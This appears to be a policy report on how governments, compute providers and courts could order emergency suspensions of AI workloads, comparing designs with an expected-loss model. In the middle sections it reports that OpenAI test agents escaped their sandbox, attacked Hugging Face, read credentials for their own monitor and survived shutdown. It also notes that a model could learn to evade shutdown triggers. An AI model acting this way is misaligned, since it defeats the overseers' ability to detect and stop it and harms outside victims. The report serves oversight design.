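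The strength of such a clause depends on how it defines a suspension. Officials could argue that an export control like the June directive is not a suspension, even if it takes models offline. The Pentagon could likewise say it was only choosing its suppliers. The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower still. It covers only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so an official could avoid it by citing a different ground. To block improvised orders reliably, a clause would have to cover any government measure whose main purpose is to take a model out of service, including threats to the compute providers that host it.

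As the clause becomes more reliable, more depends on the one body it names. If an intelligence agency learned that a model was attacking hospitals from a rented cluster, and the developer denied it, the agency would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce to go to court under Anthropic's draft. If the Secretary was too close to the developer, wanted to protect a political ally or feared a costly mistake, the agency would have no one else to ask. The same would be true if the post was vacant and nobody was sure who could sign.

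Today's overlapping powers are untidy and easy to abuse, but they give a second official a chance to act when the first does not. A sole-decider clause would remove that chance when it is most needed. The compute provider could still suspend the workload under its contract, because the draft's ban covers only government officials. The hospitals would then depend on a company that might lose a major customer by acting.

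## When more than one government can give the order

A national law can settle which official may order a suspension, but it cannot stop another country's government from ordering one too. Large compute providers have machines, offices and customers in dozens of countries, so several governments may have some power over the same workload.

### Machines, headquarters and markets

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes three ways a government can impose its rules on AI: through control of the territory where the machines are, authority over the developer, or authority over a market the developer needs. Governments can exert power over compute providers in the same ways.

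The host government has the most direct power over a data center because it controls the territory. It can send officials in, seize equipment or arrest a manager who refuses to switch a workload off. Other governments cannot do this themselves. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. States may still pass laws about conduct abroad, so their orders can conflict.

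The government of the country where a provider is headquartered can fine the parent company or prosecute its executives, who control staff and software everywhere. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 relies on this power to make American providers hand over data they control in response to a valid US demand, even when the servers are abroad. The act covers only disclosure, but Congress could write a suspension law the same way.

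A government whose residents use the model, or are harmed by it, can fine a local subsidiary, freeze local assets, block network traffic or close its market. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act rest mainly on this connection to residents. They give the Commission strong leverage over a company with large European sales, but very little over someone who has stolen the model.

Through these links, a government can affect services in other countries. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's services in India, although Nayara said that neither Indian nor American law required this. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

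### How few countries host advanced chips

Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the places where six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered AI chips in October 2023. The companies had data centers in 39 countries and territories but offered AI chips in only 30 of them. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101 cloud regions (clusters of data centers near one city) with such chips. Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the H100, then Nvidia's most powerful chip.

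In the study's terms, "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries have older chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Deserts" have no public cloud AI computing.

The census is three years old, and new data centers have probably added hosts. It also counted regions rather than chips and left out Google's own processors and private clusters, so a similar count today could miss Colossus 1, the SpaceX site that Anthropic rents. But the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally expected American regions to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so a fuller count might have shown even more concentration.

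Few governments could send someone to stop a frontier training run. A country in the Compute South could stop the copies of a model running on its territory, but the provider might serve the same users from abroad. A country with no AI data centers has fewer options. If a model on machines in Virginia attacked hospitals in Kenya, which had none of the cloud regions in the census, Kenya could order its network operators to block the attacking addresses. But it would need help from the provider, the developer or the US government to stop the model.

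Some people think building data centers could end this dependence. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that developers are so short of computing power that Europe could gain leverage by hosting more of it. *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres* is more skeptical, because an American company running a data center in Canada is still subject to orders from the US government. Both arguments are sound, because a government that hosts the machines can stop a workload but may not be able to keep one running.

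### A Dutch data center, an American provider and a Canadian developer

Suppose an American provider owns a data center in the Netherlands, where a Canadian developer rents machines to run a model that Dutch hospitals use. Suppose also that each of the three governments can legally give orders to companies within its power.

The US government could order an American provider to suspend a model hosted in the Netherlands while the Dutch government forbids the suspension. The American order would bind the parent company, whose engineers can revoke the developer's account from Seattle. The Dutch government could fine the local subsidiary, protect the data center and keep its power on. It probably could not keep the service running, because that depends on software and access rights the parent controls.

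The Dutch government met a similar limit in 2025, when it used a 1952 law to take power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. The order let the Dutch minister overrule managers in Nijmegen, but he could not make Nexperia's factory in China ship chips. China responded to the order by blocking exports from that factory, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The minister suspended the order after about seven weeks.

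European law can also forbid a company to obey a foreign order. The EU's 1996 blocking statute prohibits European companies from complying with the foreign laws it lists, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the statute could invalidate a German telecom company's decision to drop an Iranian bank, but told the German court to consider whether keeping the customer would cause the company disproportionate losses. If the EU added an American law on AI suspensions to the list, the Dutch subsidiary could face penalties for complying with a suspension order that its parent could be penalized for disobeying.

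Providers have begun preparing for this. In January 2026 AWS opened a separate European cloud in Germany. It is staffed by EU residents and designed to keep running if it loses contact with the rest of AWS. In 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. These measures protect European customers from a politically motivated cutoff, but they could also delay compliance with a justified American order to stop a dangerous model.

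If the orders were reversed, the Dutch government would demand a suspension and the US government would demand continued service. Dutch officials could have the machines shut off within minutes, and the US government could not get them turned back on by imposing a fine. But it could tell the provider to run the model in Virginia instead, if the developer supplied a copy. The Dutch order would then have stopped only one site, and the model would still be available. Moving a large training run would be much harder.

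Canada's link is to the developer, which controls its own jobs in every country. A Canadian order would therefore stop more copies than an order from either of the other governments, if the developer obeyed and its controls worked.

| Government | Ways to enforce a stop | Ways to keep the model running |
|---|---|---|
| United States, the provider's home | Penalize the parent, which can revoke the account remotely | Order the parent to offer machines in American data centers |
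| Netherlands, host of the machines and users | Enter the site, cut the power, fine the subsidiary | Penalize the subsidiary for stopping, protect the building |
| Canada, the developer's home | Order the developer to stop its jobs everywhere | Help the developer find another provider |

A workload needs machines, power, software and an open account, so a government can stop it by taking away any one of them. When governments give conflicting orders, the workload will usually stop, at least at that site, because a government that wants it to continue needs all four. This is useful if the model is attacking water utilities, but it also means that the most suspicious or most hostile government may prevail.

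A suspension law could at least let a provider facing conflicting orders ask a court to review them. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask an American judge to cancel a demand for a foreign customer's data if complying might break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. The judge weighs both countries' interests. In an AI emergency, the provider would have to stop the workload before the review, and it should save the workload's state first so that the workload can resume.

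### How the June directive looked from abroad

When export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, AWS removed them from all its regions, including those in Europe. The location of the machines made no difference, which shows how strong jurisdiction based on a company's headquarters is.

European politicians reacted angrily. According to the law professor Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, the French legislator Philippe Latombe called the directive a clear case of a "kill switch", and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony. AI Frontiers reports that Gabriel Attal, a centrist presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The European Commission was milder. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export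 controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The Commission could do little more than object, because the AI Act lets it restrict a dangerous model but not force a company to offer a model.

Christakis disputes that Washington was aiming at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and Americans lost access too. In his view, the directive singled out foreigners only because export law is about foreigners. He compares the directive to US policy in the 1990s, which restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely at home.

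Christakis's reading of the motive is persuasive, but it would not reassure a hospital in Lyon that lost a tool for finding flaws in its software. He himself objects that the directive excluded people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. It shut out allied security teams but not American criminals, and Washington did not warn its allies.

The controls probably did modest practical damage. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and that European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models. Graeme Harrison, a Calgary investor and data center operator, predicted "a chill on GW-scale training data centres outside the U.S." because Washington could ban whatever they produced. The controls lasted only 18 days, so investors may have recovered from the shock. A longer suspension would test his prediction.

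### If California orders a stop and Washington does not

In the United States, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but most of the current federal bills would leave room for a state shutdown power. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would not override stronger state laws. A developer might still argue that a state cannot stop a model that the federal government has specifically approved. That argument is most likely under the MONITOR Act, which would license models. The draft that Anthropic circulated, by contrast, would bar states from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds.

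The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, took a middle course. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the override exempted laws of general applicability and did not apply after a model was deployed. California could therefore probably have stopped a released model but not a training run. A state shutdown law written specifically for AI could not have covered an escape during training, like OpenAI's in September. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) warns that the override's scope was uncertain because no existing federal law uses "specifically regulating" to override state law.

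California does not yet have the power to order a shutdown. State lawmakers introduced bills on December 7 that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Requiring a plan falls short of the power to order a shutdown, which the governor's advisers had recommended in November. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) explains that those advisers also want developers to report most safety incidents within 48 hours. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, so California might learn of a danger before the federal government did.

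Suppose California gets the power and orders a San Francisco developer to suspend a model running in Texas. The order stands even if federal officials do nothing. California can fine the developer and sue it in state court, but it cannot send officers into a Texas data center, and it has less power over a Texas provider than over the developer. The workload would most likely stop because the developer complied and asked the provider to cut it off, as Anthropic asked AWS to do in June.

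The federal government might also take the developer's side. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a Justice Department task force, set up in January, that challenges state AI laws for interfering with interstate commerce or conflicting with federal rules. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The ruling helps California, but the pork law governed only sales within the state. An order halting computation in Texas for users nationwide goes further, and a federal judge might block it within days. An order limited to users or machines in California would be easier to defend but leave most of the danger in place.

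California also could not directly order a federal agency to stop using a copy on the agency's own machines. If the federal government wanted a provider to keep serving the military, it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give defense contracts priority. Christakis notes that the Act is better suited to directing production than to taking a product off the market. The Act also protects companies from penalties for obeying it, so a provider that received conflicting state and federal orders would probably follow the federal one.

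States can also use general laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, about four months after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. A state court could act much faster if Bonta asked for a temporary order, but he would have to show that existing law covered the danger.

### Requests, recognition and contact points

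As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically lets one government order a compute provider in another country to suspend an AI workload, or obliges the host country to answer such a request. Countries that join the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, agree to consider banning certain uses of AI at home, but the convention gives no one the power to stop a model abroad.

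Treaty proposals have focused on long-term limits. Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for halting dangerous AI work, some of which involve international agreements. Their main analysis covers technical means, such as chip tracking and data center inspections, but not who would have the authority to order a shutdown abroad. In November 2025 the three researchers and a fourth co-author published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs. The cap, backed by inspections, would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. The cap alone would not establish whom a Kenyan official should call about an attack in progress.

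Governments can cooperate without a new treaty when they have time to prepare. In January 2021, police in several countries took down Emotet, a botnet with servers around the world. Each country's police acted on their own territory under their own law, on dates they had agreed in advance. The preparation took longer than the takedown, and a frontier AI incident might leave no time for it.

The easiest improvement would be for each government to have a contact whom other governments can reach at any hour. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires this of its more than 80 member countries. Under the convention, one country can ask another to preserve computer data quickly, but there is no comparable duty to stop a workload. An AI agreement could use the same offices and add engineers who know the large providers. It could also require a government to warn other countries before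 suspending a model that their hospitals or power companies use, unless the warning would delay the suspension too long.

A formal request procedure would help countries without AI data centers most. The requesting government would identify the account or machines, describe the harm and say how long the suspension should last. The host government would then have a few hours either to order the provider to suspend the workload or to refuse the request in writing. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments should begin tracking AI chips internationally now. Tracking would support these requests, because a country cannot ask the right host for help until it knows where the workload is. Classified evidence would be an obstacle, because a host is unlikely to shut down a major company's product without seeing the evidence itself.

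Under mutual recognition, the host would carry out a foreign order without first deciding whether it was justified. The EU does this for terrorist content. Since June 2022, an authority in one member country has been able to order a hosting company in another to remove such material within an hour. The company's home authority then has 72 hours to check the order and can cancel it if it seriously violates the EU regulation or fundamental rights.

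That arrangement is harder to copy for AI. An official can read a post in a minute, while logs from a frontier model may be ambiguous and a mistaken stop could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. EU countries also share a court that can settle disputes. Close allies might agree to honor each other's orders for 24 hours and then let the host country decide for itself. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept even that, since either could use a false alarm to interrupt the other's most important training run, but they could still exchange telephone numbers.

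## How to weigh speed against accountability and combine deciders

Skipping a hearing or a judge's approval makes sense only if harm spreads because decisions are slow. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by models OpenAI was testing is a good case for checking this because OpenAI has published a timeline precise to the minute.

### From the first warning to the last shutdown

OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the break-in. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that in late May an internal team saw test agents using a shared message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the message board and decided that the test did not need to stop.

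According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff repairing an outage on July 5 noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They rebuilt the affected system overnight, but the agents were back on the internet within two days.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday, July 11. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the end of the attack to Monday, July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, that it did not know which model they used, and that it had told law enforcement. It also promised that serious alerts would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests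 that the weekend had delayed its response.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On Sunday, July 19, at 8:03 a.m. Washington time, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the company's systems. Staff began stopping the test runs at 1:37 p.m. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken those credentials.

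By July 23 OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down every workload that used this family of models. On July 29 they found another version still running and shut that down too.

### Which delays a faster decider would have removed

An official with instant powers could have done very little during the break-in. Nobody knew whose model was responsible until July 20, so if Hugging Face had telephoned an official on July 13, the official would not have known whom to order to stop. One outside compute provider was involved, the cloud company Modal. The agents had taken over a machine run by a Modal customer and used it as a relay. An order to Modal would have removed the relay but not stopped the model, which was running in OpenAI's research environment.

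Better reporting might have saved more time than faster suspension orders. OpenAI opened its security incident on July 5, and Hugging Face found its intruder about a week later. An office that received both reports could have asked whether the incidents had a common cause.

That office would also have needed a quick way to analyze the evidence. Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 events, and the commercial AI models it first tried would not analyze them because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran an openly published Chinese model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A regulator or AI safety institute that expects to judge incidents overnight should have such a model ready.

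A faster decision on the June 27 alert would not have helped. The on-call staff had evidence two weeks before the break-in but made what turned out to be the wrong decision. A different rule might have helped, such as one requiring a pause unless the staff could show that the alert was false. This is easier to say in hindsight, since such a rule would also have stopped harmless tests.

On July 19, a faster decision would have helped. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. During that time, at 10:43 a.m., the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A stop within an hour would have prevented this, although by then the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for six days.

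OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. An outside authority should want this settled too, because if a developer's own staff are unsure who may stop a test, an official who calls with an order on a weekend may not find anyone willing to carry it out.

### What OpenAI's 35-second halt changes

OpenAI's Control Room shutdown system would have removed almost none of the delay before July 19, because its 35-second shutdown starts only when someone decides to stop the job. A person still has to make that decision, even though OpenAI has connected the system to every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes during training.

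OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives time limits for the earlier steps. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes under OpenAI's pause rule to show that the alert is false. If each step takes the full time allowed, the process lasts about an hour, and the halt itself takes 1% of that time.

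A quick halt matters more when the decision is clear but the shutdown fails, as in OpenAI's September incident. Cutting that delay from two and a half hours to 35 seconds is a real improvement, but an outside authority would benefit only after learning of the danger, which could take three days under the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

Faster detection takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the models it monitors. The company wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without a human decision, according to The Next Web (2026).

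Outsiders have found it hard to check how OpenAI used the time it had. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August, about two months after staff let the June test continue. OpenAI arranged for two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the models' behavior. But it refused to send its logs to Congress, and Representative Greg Casar called the refusal deeply concerning, The Next Web reports. A suspension law could require developers and compute providers to preserve their logs after an alert and give them to whoever reviews the decision, even if the decision was not to act.

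### A simple model of the trade-off

A short formula can show how much speed is worth compared with accuracy and early review. Suppose a credible alert arrives and one body has to decide whether to suspend the workload. Then:

Expected loss = p[(1 − m)Hd + mHD] + (1 − p)fCT

The symbols mean the following:

- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- m is the chance that the decider misses a real danger.
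- f is the chance that the decider suspends a harmless workload.
- d is the delay before a suspension, in hours.
- D is the number of hours the harm lasts if the decider misses it.
- T is the number of hours a wrongful suspension lasts before a review ends it.
- H is the hourly cost of the harm, and C is the hourly cost of a wrongful suspension.

The bracketed part of the formula covers real dangers. The decider either stops the harm after d hours or misses it, and the harm continues for D hours. The last part covers false alarms, when the developer and its users may lose service for T hours.

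The figures in this example are invented. One alert in ten is real (p = 0.1). The harm costs $50 million an hour and lasts 72 hours if nobody stops it, and a wrongful suspension costs $5 million an hour.

| Decider | Delay (d) | Missed dangers (m) | Wrongful orders (f) | Time to review (T) | Expected loss per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider alone | 0.5 hours | 40% | 10% | 72 hours | $178 million |
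| Court, before any order | 24 hours | 20% | 3% | 72 hours | $178 million |
| Official, with court review after a day | 2 hours | 20% | 15% | 24 hours | $96 million |

The compute provider and the court have the same total loss, but for different reasons. About $144 million of the provider's loss comes from dangers it misses, perhaps because it cannot see inside the workload or does not want to offend a large customer. Its half-hour delay accounts for only $1.5 million, so a faster switch would barely reduce its loss. Halving the dangers it misses would cut its total loss to about $106 million. The largest part of the court's loss, $96 million, comes from the day it takes to decide.

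The official does best here because they act within two hours and a judge corrects mistakes a day later. That result depends on the figures. If a wrongful suspension costs $50 million an hour, because millions of people use the model, and the official wrongly suspends 25% of harmless workloads, the official's expected loss rises to $350 million, while the court's rises only to $265 million.

Both changes are needed to reverse the ranking. With the higher hourly cost alone, the official's loss would be $242 million, still slightly less than the court's. The official's loss exceeds the court's once the official wrongly suspends more than about 17% of harmless workloads. Whether Congress should let an official act first therefore depends heavily on how often that official would be wrong about a popular product, and there is no track record from which to estimate that rate.

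Early review matters as much as accuracy. If the official in the original example could keep a provisional order in force for 45 days, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act allows, and never lifted a mistaken order early, the expected loss would be about $809 million, more than four times the court's. Most of the official's advantage in this example comes from combining a quick order with a quick review.

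### What the model leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is deliberate misuse, because it treats every wrongful order as an honest mistake that could happen to any developer. An official who wants to punish a critic chooses the target, so the chance of a wrongful order may be close to 100% for one company and close to zero for its rivals. The official may also win concessions just by threatening an order, and the formula would count no loss because nobody suspended anything.

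In the original example, the official's expected loss per alert is about $82 million lower than the court's. If one alert in a hundred gave the official an excuse for a political suspension, each of those suspensions would have to do more than about $8 billion of damage to cancel that advantage. Lost sales over a day or two would probably not reach that figure, but the damage also includes the effect on every other developer that decides to keep quiet, which is hard to express in dollars.

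The formula also assumes harm accumulates at a steady rate, whereas a model that copies itself or recruits more machines could do more damage each hour. If the hourly harm started at $50 million and doubled every six hours, a two-hour delay would cost about $112 million instead of $100 million, and a 24-hour delay about $6.5 billion instead of $1.2 billion. Faster growth therefore mainly weakens the case for requiring a court to approve the order first. An average is also of little use for judging irreparable harm, such as the release of a pathogen, which many people would accept far more false alarms to prevent.

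Two other simplifications make ordering a suspension look better than it is. The formula assumes that a suspension ends the harm completely, but OpenAI was still finding versions of its models ten days after it began stopping the runs. It also ignores the losses from a justified suspension, such as the harmless work that stops when a compute provider cuts off a whole account.

With the same evidence, a decider can miss fewer dangers only by accepting more wrongful orders, and vice versa. A law that merely tells officials to be more careful before ordering a suspension will therefore make them miss more dangers. They can reduce both errors only by getting better evidence or by asking somebody who would make different mistakes.

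### Acting first and asking a judge afterwards

American surveillance law already lets an official act first and seek a judge's approval later. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government normally needs an order from the surveillance court before it monitors someone in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance without an order after determining that there is no time to get one and that the facts would justify it. The attorney general must make sure a judge of the court is told at the time and must apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance has to stop, and the government generally cannot use what it learned as evidence.

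A suspension law could copy most of this. The Secretary of Commerce could sign an order binding both the developer and the compute provider, and notify a duty judge by telephone. The order would lapse unless the judge confirmed it within, say, 24 hours. Anthropic's June framework included a similar option.

The arrangement should work better for AI than for surveillance in one respect, because the judge can hear from both sides. A developer knows when its model has gone offline and can have a lawyer and an engineer in front of the judge the next morning, whereas the target of secret surveillance cannot contest it and the judge hears only from the government. FISA protects communications companies from lawsuits when they help with emergency surveillance, and compute providers would need the same protection.

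The penalty for unjustified surveillance is harder to adapt to suspensions. Barring the evidence takes away much of what the government gained from the surveillance, but a judge who refuses to confirm a suspension cannot give the developer back its lost day. An official who wanted to hurt the company will already have done so. Congress could instead require the Treasury to compensate the developer and the provider, or require a public report that names the official.

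Congress would also have to resist lengthening the deadline. FISA originally gave the attorney general 24 hours to apply. Congress extended that to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. A week may be tolerable for a wiretap, but a mistaken week-long suspension would cost $840 million at $5 million an hour.

### Two officials who must agree

Requiring a second signature makes political misuse harder, at least if the second official does not depend on the first. It also prevents some honest mistakes. Suppose two officials each have the 15% rate of wrongful orders and 20% rate of missed dangers from the original example, and their errors are independent. Both would wrongly approve an order only 2.25% of the time, but at least one would miss a real danger 36% of the time.

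Requiring a second official raises the expected loss from $96 million to about $142 million if finding that official adds an hour. But when a wrongful suspension costs $50 million an hour and each official misjudges 25% of harmless workloads, requiring two officials lowers the expected loss from $350 million to $207 million. Two signatures are therefore more useful for suspending a service with millions of users than for stopping a research run that nobody outside the company relies on.

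It is optimistic to assume that two officials will err independently, because if they read the same log summary from the same developer, they will tend to make the same mistake. The second signature is more useful if it comes from someone with another source of information, such as an engineer at the compute provider or an AI safety institute that has tested the model.

Several bodies can agree fairly quickly when they have to. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023. Before the government could protect its uninsured depositors, the boards of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve had to recommend doing so, and the Treasury Secretary had to approve after consulting the president. They announced the decision that Sunday evening. But the bank was closed for the weekend, so they had time that they would not have while a model was running.

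Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, a minister who issues an interception warrant normally needs a judicial commissioner's approval before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the minister can issue it alone, and the commissioner has until the end of the third working day to approve or refuse it. Three working days would be too long for a frontier model, particularly over a holiday weekend, but later approval would work with a shorter limit that included weekends.

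### Triggers agreed in advance

Developers, providers and officials can also make most of their decisions in advance, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day before late afternoon, and until the next day if it falls 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. Nobody had to decide whether the selling was rational, and a mistaken halt would have done little harm because the pause was short.

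OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, except that people judge whether the alert is false. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On June 27 the staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. If the monitoring had given the alert the highest priority, the August rule would have required them to show that it was false in order to continue the test.

A pause can be worthwhile even if it is often wrong, as long as it is short enough. Suppose an automatic rule stops the workload after half an hour, misses 20% of real dangers, wrongly pauses half of all harmless workloads and lets those resume after six hours. With the other figures from the original example, its expected loss is about $88 million, slightly less than the official's. This assumes that people act within the six hours to keep a dangerous workload from resuming.

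The trigger has to be something people or instruments can observe, such as a model in a closed test contacting an outside computer, or a job still running a minute after its operator ordered it to stop. "An imminent catastrophic risk" would not work as a trigger, because the staff would spend the half hour arguing about what it meant.

OpenAI's rule binds only its own staff, and the company can change or ignore it. A regulator could make such a rule binding on developers. A developer's contract with its compute provider could also require the provider to suspend the account if the developer has not paused the job ten minutes after the deadline. Because the developer would have agreed to this in advance, the provider would have much less reason to fear a lawsuit. This contract term would not work where the developer owns the data center.

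Known triggers can be manipulated. A rival or a foreign government could try to set one off to interrupt an important training run. A developer could tune its monitoring to raise fewer alerts, and a capable model might learn what sets off the trigger and avoid it, so somebody still needs the power to order a suspension when no trigger has fired.

### How grid operators order power cuts

Electricity is a clear case of a society giving technical staff the power to cause great harm to prevent something worse. When demand threatens to exceed supply, the control room of an American grid operator can order utilities to cut off customers without first getting approval from a minister or judge. The utilities must obey unless they physically cannot or would break a safety or legal requirement.

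Texas came close to a complete blackout early on February 15, 2021, during a winter storm. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, many of the remaining power plants would have disconnected to avoid damage. Operators at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to make huge power cuts, and the frequency recovered. Had it dropped below 59.3 hertz, automatic switches would have started cutting customers off without an order.

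The order probably saved the grid, but millions of homes lost power, many for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from cold. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT was immune from lawsuits. Operators may act more readily if they know nobody can sue their employer for a hard decision, but the people they harm must then rely on regulators and inquiries for an explanation.

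An AI equivalent would be a staffed desk with standing authority to order any large compute provider to suspend a workload. Its engineers would train for the job, work in shifts and follow published procedures. An official would have to confirm their orders within hours. The automatic switches in Texas are also worth copying, because they operate only if people don't act in time.

The main difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of grid frequency, a single number that every operator can read at once and that shows how close the system is to collapse. An engineer at an AI desk would have to work out whether an alert from a developer, a complaint from a victim and perhaps traffic records from a provider concerned the same event. The engineer's independence would matter more than a grid operator's, because that judgment would be open to argument.

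Grid operators should not decide whether to suspend an AI workload, because they know about electricity rather than AI models. A 2025 Texas law lets them have large new users, such as data centers, disconnected during a power shortage, but it does not let them act because of what a workload is doing.

### One emergency, hour by hour

An invented case shows how the designs differ. A developer is training a model on machines it rents from a compute provider in Ohio. At 1 a.m. on a Saturday, agents in the training run start breaking into a hospital group's computers. The developer's staff get an alert at 1:30 but suspect the traffic is part of a security exercise the hospitals commissioned. Only one manager at the hospital group could confirm this, and she will not answer her phone until 9 a.m. At 2 a.m. the hospitals' security team traces the attack to the provider and calls for help.

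| Time | Advance trigger | Grid-style desk | Official first, judge later | Two officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 a.m. | Alert starts a 30-minute clock | No call yet | No call yet | No call yet |
| 2:00 a.m. | Clock runs out; developer pauses the run | Engineer takes the call | Duty officer takes the call | Duty officer takes the call |
| 2:30 a.m. | Run stays paused | Engineer orders the provider to cut the account | Duty officer checks the provider's records | Duty officer checks the provider's records |
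| 4:00 a.m. | Run stays paused | Account stays cut off | Secretary orders developer and provider to stop; judge is told | Secretary signs; the other official is on a flight |
| 7:00 a.m. | Run stays paused | Official confirms the order | Lawyers prepare the application | The other official lands and signs; provider cuts the account |
| 9:00 a.m. | Manager answers her phone | Manager answers her phone | Manager answers her phone | Manager answers her phone |

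If the manager says there was no exercise, the attack was real. At $50 million of damage an hour, it has done $50 million under the advance trigger, $75 million under the desk, $150 million under the single official and $300 million under the two officials. If the government had needed a court order first and obtained it in 24 hours, the damage would have been $1.2 billion.

If she confirms the exercise, the suspension was a mistake and everyone can lift it at 9 a.m. By then, at $5 million an hour, it has cost $35 million under the advance trigger, $32.5 million under the desk, $25 million under the single official and $10 million under the two officials. Compared with two officials, the trigger saves $250 million when the attack is real and wastes $25 million when it is not, so it is cheaper on average if more than one such alert in eleven is real. If a mistaken stop cost $50 million an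 hour, half of the alerts would have to be real for the trigger to break even.

The designs also fail in different ways. If the developer's staff ignore the clock, the trigger depends on the provider to cut the account at 2:10, which works only if their contract requires it and the provider also receives the alert. If the Secretary is a friend of the developer's chief executive, both designs that need the Secretary's signature may produce no order. The desk could still act, but an official under political pressure might refuse to confirm its order at 7 a.m.

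These designs also work in sequence. The trigger could pause the run for 12 hours, the Secretary could extend the pause for a day, and a judge would have to approve anything longer. Each step would require more evidence and a more accountable decider than the one before. The handovers are the weak points. If the 12 hours ended at 2 p.m. and nobody had reached the Secretary, the law would have to specify whether the run restarted or stayed paused. Restarting would expose the hospitals again, while an indefinite pause would let an official extend a suspension without signing anything. As a compromise, the law could extend the pause once, for a few hours, and send the question to the duty judge.

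Suspended work can resume in part or under restrictions. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads one at a time and let some resume under tighter controls while others waited for changes. The judge in this case could let the training run resume without internet access while the investigation continued. This would reduce the harm from a mistaken suspension without exposing the hospitals again.
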